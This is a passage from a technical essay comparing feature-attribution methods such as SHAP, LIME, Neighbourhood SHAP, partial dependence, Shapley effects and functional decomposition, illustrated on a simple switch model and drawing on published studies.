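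The last two rows agree because the switch model has no piece that involves all three features. Shapley and equal weighting both give a feature the whole of any piece that belongs to it alone, and half of any piece it shares with one other feature. When three features share a piece, Shapley gives each a third of it, while equal weighting gives each a quarter. For example, if the model is x1·x2·x3, all three features equal 1 and masked features become zero, the Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to the output of 1. The equal-weight values are 1/4 each and add up to only 0.75. When ten features share a piece, each gets a tenth under Shapley and 1/512 under equal weighting. A neural network can contain many such interactions, so we can't infer from the agreement at A how the rules compare on a real model.

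Even the sign of an attribution can depend on the kernel. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with only one of the two, and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, the symptom added first raises the score by 5 and the other lowers it by 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average, +1. Under LIME's narrowest kernel, only the removal of a single symptom counts. Removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5, so each gets −3. With the LIME kernel used for the switch model, the attributions change sign at a kernel width of about 1.4. Both signs are sensible, because the two symptoms together raise the score from a healthy person's 0 to 2, but removing either one would raise it further.

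In 2016, Lundberg and Lee found the same kind of reversal in a fitted model. They explained one input to a decision tree that used ten features, repeating each estimate 200 times at every sample size. LIME and the Shapley kernel gave some features effects of opposite sign. For a sparser tree that used only 3 of 100 features, the sizes of the effects differed noticeably. Lundberg and Lee attribute the differences to the kernels, but they ran LIME in its standard software, so other settings may have contributed. They also tested only one input to each of two trees, which is too few to estimate how often signs reverse in practice.

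The 2017 paper also tested which answer people prefer. Thirty people divided the sickness score between the two symptoms, and 52 divided a profit among three men who were paid according to their highest individual score on a set of questions. The men got 5, 4 and 0 answers right and earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because either of the first two men could have earned the first $4 alone, so they split it equally, and only the best player added the last dollar. People's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method, DeepLIFT. This is evidence that the Shapley split seems fair to people in small, fully described problems, but it is weaker evidence about explanations of a neural network, whose workings the user does not know in advance.

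### Reference data and sampling error

The uniqueness theorem applies once someone has chosen a value function, but it doesn't determine which masked outputs that function should use. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists many ways to choose the function and concludes that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That goes too far, since the theorem still removes the choice of kernel and fixes how to divide any given set of masked outputs among the features.

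One part of the choice is the reference data. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), a reference input of (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, x1 has the same value in both inputs and x2 gets all of the credit. Sarpong and Commey use this example to argue that attributions can disagree without either of them being wrong. The switch model shows the same effect. Here are the Shapley values at A for three choices of reference data:

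| Reference data | Average output | x1 | x2 | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Only inputs with s = −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Input B alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Each row correctly accounts for the difference between the prediction of 0.8 and that row's average output. If every reference input has s = −1, the switch has the same value in A as in all of them, so it gets no credit. If the reference is B, only the switch differs, so it gets the whole difference of 0.2. A bank must also choose a reference when it explains a refused loan. It can compare the applicant with all applicants, with applicants in the same line of work or with someone it approved, and the Shapley rule does not determine which comparison to use.

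Sampling adds another source of variation. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^M masks, which is 8 for the switch model but over a billion for 30 features. According to *RelShap* (2026), KernelSHAP uses every mask if the user's budget allows it and otherwise draws a random sample. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that no sampling uncertainty remains once every mask is included. For larger problems, it proposes sampling without replacement, which also provides a way to estimate the error in the values.

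Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied the error that sampling causes. They proved that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the number of masks grows, but could not prove that the estimates are unbiased for a fixed number of masks. They then derived a provably unbiased version and ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census income model. Random variation accounted for nearly all of the error in both. The original had almost no bias and varied much less, so they recommend it over the unbiased version. They also found that estimates converge faster if each sampled mask is paired with its opposite, which swaps the known and masked features.

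The choice of surrogate can also improve the estimates. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* describes PolySHAP, which adds products of features to the regression. This surrogate gives the same Shapley values as the linear one when all masks are used with suitable weights, but it can give better estimates from a sample of masks because it can fit the model's interactions more closely.

In practice, the reference data are often a sample as well. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares explanations that use 100 reference rows, drawn with five different random seeds. The KernelSHAP runs used at most 1,024 masks, and the software's seed did not fully control which masks it drew, so the study does not attribute all of the variation to the reference rows. A user who runs SHAP twice and gets two answers has the same difficulty telling how much of the difference comes from the reference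 rows and how much from the masks.

Unlike the uncertainty from the choice of reference data, sampling error shrinks with more computing power, because the estimates approach the exact Shapley values for the chosen value function.

### True to the model or true to the data?

The most disputed part of the value function is how to fill in masked features when features depend on one another. The two main methods are marginal (or interventional) filling, which draws the masked features from the reference data regardless of the known ones, and conditional (or observational) filling, which draws them only from cases that match the known features. The methods agree when the features are independent, as they are in the switch model, so the values at A and B are the same with either method.

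Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a very simple model. The model is f = x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1 that the model ignores. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both equal 1, the prediction is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide:

| Known features | Output, marginal filling | Output, conditional filling |
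|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values (x1, x2) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Under marginal filling, knowing x2 leaves x1 as uncertain as before, so x2 gets no credit. Under conditional filling, knowing x2 reveals x1, so the two features share the credit equally. Both results satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the axioms apply to the value function and not directly to the model. The axiom that a feature with no effect gets no credit does not rule out crediting x2, because x2 affects the conditional value function.

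Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, but suggested marginal filling as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal filling. In their view, the inputs to an algorithm are the causes of its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, an analyst should therefore set it to a value and let the others vary as they normally do, which is what marginal filling does. Conditional filling also changes the other inputs, so it mixes their effects with the effect of the one being studied.

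Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal filling combines parts of different cases into inputs that could never occur, such as an image with pixels from two different digits. A neural network has not learned to handle such inputs, so its outputs on them may be meaningless. They tested this on 10,000 synthetic data points with 20 features. In the normal points, all features followed the same hidden value, while in the outliers, the first five took the opposite value. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation had to rank those five features highest. With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because the method created outliers of its own by combining features from incompatible points. Conditional filling had a far lower error rate.

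*Explaining by Removing* also argues from probability theory that if a model's output estimates a probability, its output for partly known inputs should too. Only averaging the model's output over the masked features, conditional on the known ones, keeps all these estimates consistent with one another and with the data's actual distribution.

Both sides appeal to audits for discrimination, where their disagreement is clearest. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but under marginal filling its average Shapley value for sex fell to zero. Under conditional filling, the two networks had similar explanations. Sundararajan and Najmi worry instead about a bank that has kept a feature out of its model, as it may be required to do.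 Conditional filling can still give the feature credit and lead an auditor to conclude that the model uses it. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression did not use seven of its ten features, but conditional filling gave those seven credit too.

The disagreement is over whether two models that behave identically on all realistic inputs should get the same explanation. The models f = x1 and f = x2 always give the same output if x2 is a copy of x1. Conditional filling explains them identically, while marginal filling credits x1 in one and x2 in the other. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if the sensor for x2 broke needs to tell the two models apart, but a regulator who wants to know whether outcomes follow x2 does not. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate, about whether a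 feature the model doesn't use should get credit for helping to predict the features it does use.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. Marginal filling is "true to the model" and suits an applicant who wants to know how a bank's model scored her. Conditional filling is "true to the data" and suits a scientist who uses a model to learn about the world. They tested each case:

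- For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and used each applicant's Shapley values to choose up to ten features to move to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when the values came from marginal filling.
- For biology, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional filling found more of the 40 when they explained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from each group of similar genes.

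The loan result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature equals the change in the score from moving that feature to its average, which is what the test measured. The biology result depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over similar genes, marginal filling also found more of the 40. Training the elastic net took seconds, while conditional filling took six hours. This suggests that a scientist may do better to choose a model that spreads credit among related features than to rely on the explanation to spread it.

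When features are partly correlated, conditional filling moves only some of the credit between them. One of Chen and colleagues' simulations used the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features with mean zero. Marginal filling gives (1, 2, 3) however strongly the features are correlated. If x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, conditional filling gives 2 + ρ/2 to x2 and 3 − ρ/2 to x3, so both get 2.5 when one is a copy of the other.

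In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) argue that marginal filling makes explanations depend on how the model behaves outside the data, and that conditional filling makes them depend too much on the data's distribution. As a compromise, they keep the interventional approach but evaluate the model only on realistic inputs.

Marginal filling remains the usual choice in practice. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software use it by default. Conditional filling is harder because it requires an estimate of how the masked features are distributed for every set of known ones. Exact matches in the data can't provide this estimate when features are continuous. If no other case shares any of the input's values, the first feature revealed identifies the case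 and gets all of the credit. Averaged over all orders, every feature then gets the same amount, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Counting near matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be. The *shapr* package offers a range of estimation methods, and its user has to choose one to get a single set of conditional Shapley values.

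## How local is a Shapley value?

At input A, the switch model returns x1, so changing only x2 would leave the output at 0.8. Yet the Shapley value of x2 is 0.15. Sampling error and correlation can't explain this, because the calculation used all eight masks and the features are independent.

The credit comes from the masks that hide the switch. While s is unknown, the value function averages over both of its positions, and in one of them the model returns x2. Suppose that s = −1 with probability p. Learning that x2 = 0.6 then raises the expected output by (1 − p) · 0.6 if the switch is still unknown, and by nothing if the switch is known to be −1. The switch arrives after x2 in half of all orders, so the Shapley value of x2 at A is

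φ(x2) = (1 − p) · x2 / 2.

With p = 0.5, this gives 0.15. The credit depends on how often the model behaves differently elsewhere:

| Share of inputs with s = −1 | x1 | x2 | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.796 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model, the input and the output are the same in every row. The credit also depends on what the model does in the other branch. If the model returned 10·x2 when s = +1, x2 would get 1.5 at A and the switch would get −1.3, even though the model's outputs for inputs with s = −1 would be unchanged.

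The effect can be large enough to change the ranking of the features. At x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.9 and s = −1, the model returns 0.2, and the Shapley values for (x1, x2, s) are (0.15, 0.225, −0.175). The model ignores x2 at this input, yet x2 has the largest Shapley value. With p = 0.5, for one input in six, the ignored feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than the feature the model returns.

LIME has the same problem in a milder form, because its weight for x2 at A approaches zero only as the kernel width shrinks to zero.

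### The theorem for piecewise linear models

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers models that divide the inputs into boxes and apply a different linear formula in each. A box sets a separate range for each feature, such as income below 30,000 and age above 40. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature j is a sum over all the boxes, including those that do not contain the input:

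φj = Σk [ Bjk + ajk · (xj − mjk) · cjk ]

- ajk is the slope for feature j in box k.
- mjk is the average of feature j over the range that box k allows.
- cjk is the probability of landing in box k once feature j and the features before it are known, averaged over all orders of arrival. It counts as zero in any order where a known value lies outside the box.
- Bjk is the credit that feature j gets for making box k more or less likely. It is zero if the box places no limit on feature j.

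For x2 at A, the box with s = −1 contributes nothing because its slope for x2 is zero. The box with s = +1 has a slope of 1, an average of 0 and a probability term of (1 − p)/2, which gives the formula above.

Amoukou and Brunel conclude that Shapley values can credit a feature that is both "locally irrelevant" and "globally irrelevant". By "globally irrelevant" they mean only that the feature doesn't set the boundary of any box. x2 meets that definition, even though the model returns x2 for half of all inputs. If a feature has a slope of zero in every box and sets no boundary, every term in the sum is zero, so its Shapley value is zero too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Shapley values credit features the model never uses, though a reader of the paper's abstract might think it does.

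Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer more exact terms. They call a feature pointwise irrelevant if its slope at the input is zero, locally irrelevant if it has no effect throughout some neighbourhood of the input, and globally irrelevant if it has no effect anywhere. The table adds a further case, which describes x2 at A more fully:

| In what sense the feature is irrelevant | Example | Shapley value |
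|---|---|---|
| Zero slope at the input | x = 0 in the model x², with x uniform on [−1, 1] | −0.33 |
| No effect near the input | x = 3 in a model that returns x up to 1 and 1 beyond it, with x uniform on [0, 4] | 0.125 |
| No effect at any value, if the other features stay as they are | x2 at A | 0.15 |
| No effect at any input | A feature the model never uses | 0 |

A feature can deserve credit even where the slope is zero. In the model x², moving x away from 0 would raise the output, so x = 0 accounts for the output being below average. The credit for x2 at A is harder to defend, because no change to x2 alone would affect the output.

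Conversely, an influential feature can get a value of zero because, as Amoukou and Brunel note, positive and negative changes can cancel. If the sickness score for a patient with both fever and cough were 0 instead of 2, each symptom would raise the score by 5 when added first and lower it by 5 when added second. Both symptoms would get a value of zero, although removing either one would raise the score to 5.

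### From boxes to ReLU networks

A network of relu units is also piecewise linear, and Amoukou and Brunel extend their conclusion to such networks. Their formula doesn't carry over directly, because the proof relies on the linear regions being boxes. A box sets a separate range for each feature, so the probability of landing in it is a product with one factor per feature. In a relu network, each unit switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so the boundaries between regions are usually slanted.

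The underlying argument also holds without boxes. Masking replaces some of the input's values, which can move the input into other linear regions, and the value function averages the network's outputs over these altered inputs. A single unit, relu(x1 + x2), shows the effect when both features are uniform on [−1, 1]. At x1 = −0.6 and x2 = 0.2, the unit is off and both slopes are zero, but the Shapley values are about −0.327 and −0.007. They account for the difference between the output, 0, and its average, 1/3.

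The switch model is itself a two-unit ReLU network, so a feature in a ReLU network can get credit without having any effect at the input. How much this matters in a large trained network is an empirical question. A densely connected network seldom has a slope of exactly zero, so the more likely problem is credit that is out of proportion to a feature's local effect.

### Is behaviour elsewhere part of the question?

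Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the credit for x2 is not a mistake. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) argues that attributions are contrastive, meaning they explain why the model gave this output and not another. The reference data determine the contrast, so users should choose them deliberately. At A, the attributions explain why the output is 0.8 when the average is 0, and that average includes inputs for which the model returns x2.

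Merrick and Taly's approach computes Shapley values against one reference input at a time, which shows how the 0.15 arises. The value for x2 is 0 against every reference with s = −1 and averages 0.3 against references with s = +1. The reported 0.15 is the mean of these two quite different values.

The reply is right that the value depends on the question, but it does not fully justify the credit. Suppose x2 at A were 0.9 instead of 0.6. The output would still be 0.8 and the average still 0, so the gap to explain would be the same. Yet the credit for x2 would rise from 0.15 to 0.225, and the credit for the switch would fall from 0.05 to −0.025. The two credits always sum to 0.2, and the value of x2 affects only how that total is divided. The division comes from averaging over orders of arrival, some of which pass through a hypothetical input that has A's value of x2 but the opposite switch.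 The contrast with the average does not require dividing the credit this way.

The reply also limits what users may conclude. An applicant at A who sees +0.15 for x2 might reasonably try to raise her score by increasing x2, but her score would not change. She cannot even conclude that the model used x2 in her case. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses x2 at all can conclude more, because with marginal filling and an exact calculation, a non-zero value proves that x2 affects the output for some combination of inputs.

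### Drawing the reference data from nearby

Users can get a more local explanation by comparing the input with similar cases instead of the whole population. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for this called Neighbourhood SHAP. Its motivating example is a model that returns 2·x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise, with both features normally distributed around zero. At x2 = 2, the ordinary Shapley value of x1 is 3.75 for every positive x1, however far the input is from the boundary at x1 = 0. Under Neighbourhood SHAP, the credit for x1 shrinks as the input moves away from the boundary.

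The method gives each reference case a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the input on the masked features and σ is the bandwidth. The value function is a weighted average of the model's outputs. The formula looks like LIME's kernel, but LIME's standard distance for tabular data only counts changed bins. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that LIME can therefore give more weight to a copy of the input with one feature changed from 1 to 10,000 than to a copy with two features changed from 1 to 2.

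Applied to A with ordinary straight-line distance, Neighbourhood SHAP gives:

| Bandwidth σ | Average output nearby | x1 | x2 | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary SHAP) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At a bandwidth of 1, the credit for x2 has almost disappeared, because cases with the opposite switch are too far away to count for much. The credit for x1 has also fallen, because the values now add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output nearby, and that difference shrinks to zero as the neighbourhood does. The values therefore leave out part of the gap between the prediction and the population average. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest reporting the missing part separately as "Anti-Neighbourhood SHAP". At a bandwidth of 1, it is about 0.17 for x1,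 0.15 for x2 and 0.05 for the switch.

Neighbourhood SHAP still satisfies Shapley's axioms, because it changes only the value function. However, the user must now pick a bandwidth and a measure of distance, the kind of choice that the Shapley kernel had removed. Narrow bandwidths also make the estimates noisier where data are sparse, and distances become less meaningful as the number of features grows. In tests on several datasets, values computed with narrow bandwidths predicted the model's outputs near the input better than those computed with wide ones, but the advantage was smaller when there were more features. The user can try another bandwidth by changing the weights, without running the model again. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the values over a range of bandwidths.

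Such plots can show a feature's value changing sign. For one hot day in a dataset of bicycle rentals, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive value, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow bandwidth gave it a negative one. Both can be right, since people rent more bicycles on a hot day than on an average day but may rent fewer as a hot day gets hotter. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues support this by reporting that the correlation between temperature and rentals is +0.47 overall and −0.08 among days of similar temperature. The second correlation is very weak and describes actual rentals, not the model's predictions, so it is little evidence that the negative value is correct.

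Neighbourhood SHAP also reduces the problem of unrealistic inputs, because mixing the values of similar cases is less likely to produce an impossible case. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested this with a model built to deceive, which predicted reoffending from race alone when an input looked real and from an unrelated column when the input looked like a product of masking. For ten randomly chosen people, Neighbourhood SHAP gave the unrelated column no credit and gave race a larger share than KernelSHAP did.

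Distance is a crude way to choose a comparison group, though. Comparing A only with inputs that have s = −1 removes the credit for x2 and still leaves x1 with the whole output. A distance-based neighbourhood can't do this because it also restricts x1 and x2. But restricting only the switch requires knowing in advance that the switch separates the model's two kinds of behaviour. Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, is meant to find such comparison groups from the data.

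### Measuring locality by variety

The arguments so far concern what goes into a single explanation, but *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) looks at how much a method's explanations vary across a dataset. By its definition, a method is fully global if it gives every input the same explanation, and fully local if its explanations are spread evenly over all possible explanations.

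Their score, Wasserstein Globalness, treats each attribution as a point in space, with one coordinate per feature. It shifts the cloud of points so that its average is zero, then compares it with points spread evenly through a ball. The radius of the ball is the length of the longest attribution from any of the methods under comparison. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points must move, at a minimum, to turn one cloud into the other:

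G = ( min E[ d(x, y)^p ] )^(1/p)

Here x is a point in the cloud of explanations, y is its destination in the ball, d is the distance between them, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing points in the cloud with points in the ball. The experiments use p = 2. Hill and colleagues rescale the result so that an even spread scores 0 and a single repeated explanation scores 1. They prefer this distance to entropy, a common measure of spread, because entropy ignores how different the explanations are from one another.

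In the experiments, SAGE, a Shapley-based method that produces one list for the whole model, scores 1 by construction. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks) score low on image data. Averaging a gradient over noisy copies of the input raises the gradient's score, which approaches 1 when the noise is large. The comparison does not include LIME or KernelSHAP.

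Hill and colleagues propose the score as a tie-breaker and do not treat a low score as a virtue. They argue that if two methods describe the model equally well, the one with less varied explanations is simpler. For a classifier of handwritten digits, four methods scored between 98.1 and 98.2 on a test that reveals the most important pixels first and tracks the classifier's accuracy. By the tie-breaker, the user should choose the smoothed gradient, the most global of the four. On the more complex image datasets, the least global gradient methods did relatively poorly on such tests.

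Variety is a poor measure of how local an explanation is in the sense that matters for x2, because the score doesn't take the model into account. A program that returned evenly spread random numbers would score 0, the most local score possible. LIME's variation between runs would also tend to make it look more local. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so it scores 1, even though it describes the model exactly around every input.

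In the switch model, the score even ranks the methods in the wrong order. It rates the gradient as more global than the Shapley values, although the gradient depends only on the branch in use and the Shapley values depend on both branches. The gradient for x1 and x2 is (1, 0) at half of the inputs and (0, 1) at the other half. With a ball of radius 1, it scores 0.89, close to fully global. The Shapley values of x1 and x2 change with every input and score below 0.76.

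The upper end of the scale is unreliable too. If a model returned x1 in one branch and −x1 in the other, its slopes would be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the same calculation would give 1.14. Two opposite explanations would then count as more global than a single explanation for every input, because shifting the explanations to an average of zero puts a single repeated explanation at the centre of the ball, the point with the smallest average distance to the rest of the ball.

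## Can one global explanation describe a non-linear network?

We can define the switch model in two lines, but nobody can do that for a trained network, so analysts rely on summaries that work for any model. Comparing these summaries with the switch model's definition shows what each one leaves out.

The most direct summary is a global surrogate. For the switch model, least squares gives the linear surrogate

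g = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2,

with no weight on the switch. A rise in x1 raises the output one for one at half of the inputs and has no effect at the other half, so the best single slope is the average, 0.5. The output has a variance of 1/3 and the surrogate a variance of 1/6, so the surrogate explains half of the variance. Its slopes are nevertheless wrong at every input, because the true slopes for x1 and x2 are always 1 and 0 in one order or the other. At A and B, where the model returns 0.8 and 0.6, the surrogate returns 0.7 both times.

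Replacing each slope with a flexible curve does not help. With independent features, the best curve for x1 is the model's average output at each value of x1, which is the straight line x1/2, and the best curve for s is flat. The other half of the variance comes from the term s·(x2 − x1)/2, and no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce any of it, even with unlimited data. A surrogate with separate slopes for the two positions of the switch would match the model exactly, but the analyst would first have to know to split on the switch.

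### Partial dependence and single-input curves

Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, needs no fitting. The analyst sets one feature to a value z in every row of the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's outputs:

PDj(z) = average over the data of f(xj = z, other features as observed).

Plotting this average against z gives one curve per feature. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) points out that Shapley value functions use the same average. With marginal filling, the output when only x1 is known is the partial dependence on x1. At x1 = 0.8 this is 0.4, the value that LIME and SHAP both used at A for the mask that keeps only x1.

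In the switch model, the curves for x1 and x2 are lines with a slope of 0.5. Flipping the switch s raises the output at some inputs and lowers it at others, by 2/3 on average, but the curve for s is flat at zero because x1 and x2 have the same average. Someone who saw only these three plots would wrongly conclude that the switch doesn't matter.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) draws a separate curve for each input, varying one feature while holding that input's other features fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, and it can hide differences between them. For x1 in the switch model, half of the ICE curves have a slope of 1 and half are flat, so the average has a slope of 0.5 even though no individual curve does.

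One simulation by Goldstein and colleagues closely resembles the switch model. The outcome changes with x2 at a slope of −5 when x3 is negative and +5 otherwise. They fitted an ensemble of decision trees to 1,000 simulated cases and found that the partial dependence curve for x2 was nearly flat, while the single-input curves clearly rose or fell. A random forest trained on Boston house prices behaved similarly. On average, the age of an area's homes hardly affected the predicted price, but the single-input curves went both up and down, and the resulting differences reached about 14% of the range of prices. When they coloured the curves by number of rooms, they saw that predictions tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones.

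If a feature has no interactions, its curves are all parallel, so the plot also shows whether a single curve is enough. When the curves are not parallel, the analyst has one curve per input and still has to find out which other feature accounts for their different shapes.

When features are correlated, partial dependence relies on unrealistic inputs, as marginal filling does. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates this with 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. The average at x1 = 0.3 includes values of x2 that never occur with that value of x1. Averaging only over cases with x1 near 0.3 avoids such combinations but mixes the effects of the two features. If the model is x1 + x2 and x2 nearly equals x1, the curve for x1 has a slope of about 2, although the model's slope in x1 is 1.

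Apley's remedy, called accumulated local effects, averages slopes instead of outputs. At each value of x1, it averages the model's slopes for x1 over the cases with roughly that value, then adds up these averages from the lowest value to the highest. For x1 + x2, this gives the correct slope of 1. For the switch model, it gives the same three lines as partial dependence because it still averages slopes of 1 and 0.

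### Shapley effects and SAGE

Other global summaries replace the curves with one number per feature. Shapley effects, which the statistician Art Owen proposed in 2014, apply the Shapley formula to the variance of the output. The value function is

v(S) = Var( E[f | features in S] ),

which is the variance of the best prediction of the output from the features in S alone. Dividing by the total variance turns the results into shares that add up to 1. For the switch model, the value function is:

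| Known features | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | 0.25 |
| x2 | 0.25 |
| s | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 0.5 |
| x1, s | 0.5 |
| x2, s | 0.5 |
| all | 1 |

Averaging each feature's contribution over the six orders in which the features can be added gives Shapley effects of 0.375 each for x1 and x2, and 0.25 for the switch s. The switch explains none of the output's variance by itself, but its Shapley effect is above zero because knowing s doubles the share of variance that x1 or x2 explains.

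Two older measures, the main and total Sobol indices, avoid having to divide interactions. The main effect leaves them out, and the total effect counts each interaction in full for every feature involved. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, use main and total effects as reference points for judging other explanations. (The first author, Sarah Tan, is not the Tan who proposed GLIME.) In the switch model, the Shapley effects lie halfway between the two:

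| Measure | x1 | x2 | s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley effect | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Amoukou and Brunel see an advantage in Shapley effects over local Shapley values. Learning another feature can never reduce the explained variance, so Shapley effects are never negative, and positive and negative changes cannot cancel.

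However, the effects don't show the direction or form of a feature's influence. If the model instead returned x2 when s = −1 and x1 when s = +1, the Shapley effects would be exactly the same, although the output would differ at almost every input. An auditor who sees 0.25 for s learns that the switch matters, but not what it does. The effects also don't describe individual cases. In an example from Borgonovo and colleagues, the features that matter most to one policyholder's premium can differ from those that matter most across the insurer's portfolio.

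SAGE uses the Shapley formula to divide up a model's accuracy rather than its predictions, as Tan and colleagues note. Its value function is the reduction in the model's average error, measured against the true labels, when the features in S are available instead of none. If the labels equal the switch model's outputs and the error is squared error, SAGE gives (0.125, 0.125, 0.083) for (x1, x2, s), which are the Shapley effects multiplied by the variance of 1/3. If the labels are random noise with a mean of zero, the same model gets (−0.125, −0.125, −0.083), because using any of the features makes its predictions worse. SAGE therefore suits a developer who wants to know which features make a model accurate, while Shapley effects suit an auditor who wants to know which features change its output.

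### Functional decomposition

A global explanation can be exact if it includes the interactions. Functional decomposition, also known as functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), writes a model with d features as

f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + … + f12…d(x1, …, xd).

The constant f0 is the average output. The main effect fi is the average output at a given value of xi, minus f0. The pairwise term fij is the average output at given values of xi and xj, minus f0 and the two main effects, and higher terms follow the same pattern. If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. For the switch model, only four terms remain:

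f = x1/2 + x2/2 − s·x1/2 + s·x2/2.

The first two terms form the best additive surrogate, and the last two are the interactions it omits. Each term accounts for a quarter of the variance.

This formula gives both the local and the global view. At A, its four terms are the pieces that Shapley's proof divides equally among the features each piece involves. At B, the last two terms change sign. Dividing each term's variance, instead of its value, equally among its features gives the Shapley effects.

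The drawback is that a model with d features can need 2^d terms, one for each mask. Stopping at pairs still leaves 435 pairwise terms for 30 features, each a surface instead of a curve, and may miss the most important behaviour. For example, if x1, x2 and x3 are independent with a mean of zero, their product has no main effects or pairwise terms, so a summary that stops at pairs shows nothing.

The terms depend on the data as well as the model. If s is −1 for 90% of inputs, the main effects of the same switch model become 0.9·x1 and 0.1·x2. When features are correlated, there is also more than one reasonable way to separate main effects from interactions. Apley proves that accumulated local effects give an exact decomposition, which differs from the functional ANOVA versions that others have developed for correlated features.

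### Why the two views agree for additive models

In an additive model, every interaction term is zero. Under marginal filling, revealing feature i changes the value function by fi(xi) minus the average of fi, regardless of which features are already known, so this difference is the feature's Shapley value. Plotting a feature's Shapley values against its input values gives a single curve, the partial dependence curve shifted to have mean zero. The loan applicant can read her explanation off the auditor's plots by finding her value on each curve.

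Conversely, if each feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature's own value, the model is additive. By local accuracy, the Shapley values and a constant add up to the output at every input, so the output is a sum of single-feature functions. So in any model with interactions, some feature's Shapley value must change while the feature itself stays the same, as happens to x1 between A and B. Amoukou and Brunel cite work by Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) on the additive case, and add that there is little theory of what Shapley values and LIME measure for models that are neither linear nor additive.

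### Additive surrogates of trained networks

In the earlier paper *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) tested how much of a trained network single-feature curves can capture. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on five tabular datasets, then fitted additive surrogates to the networks' outputs. They built the surrogates' curves from either small decision trees or splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The table shows the typical gap (root mean squared error) between the network and each surrogate, and between the network and a sum of partial dependence curves.

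| Dataset | Tree curves | Spline curves | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Loan risk | 1.74 | 1.71 | 3.85 |
| Telescope signals | 1.78 | 1.75 | 3.17 |
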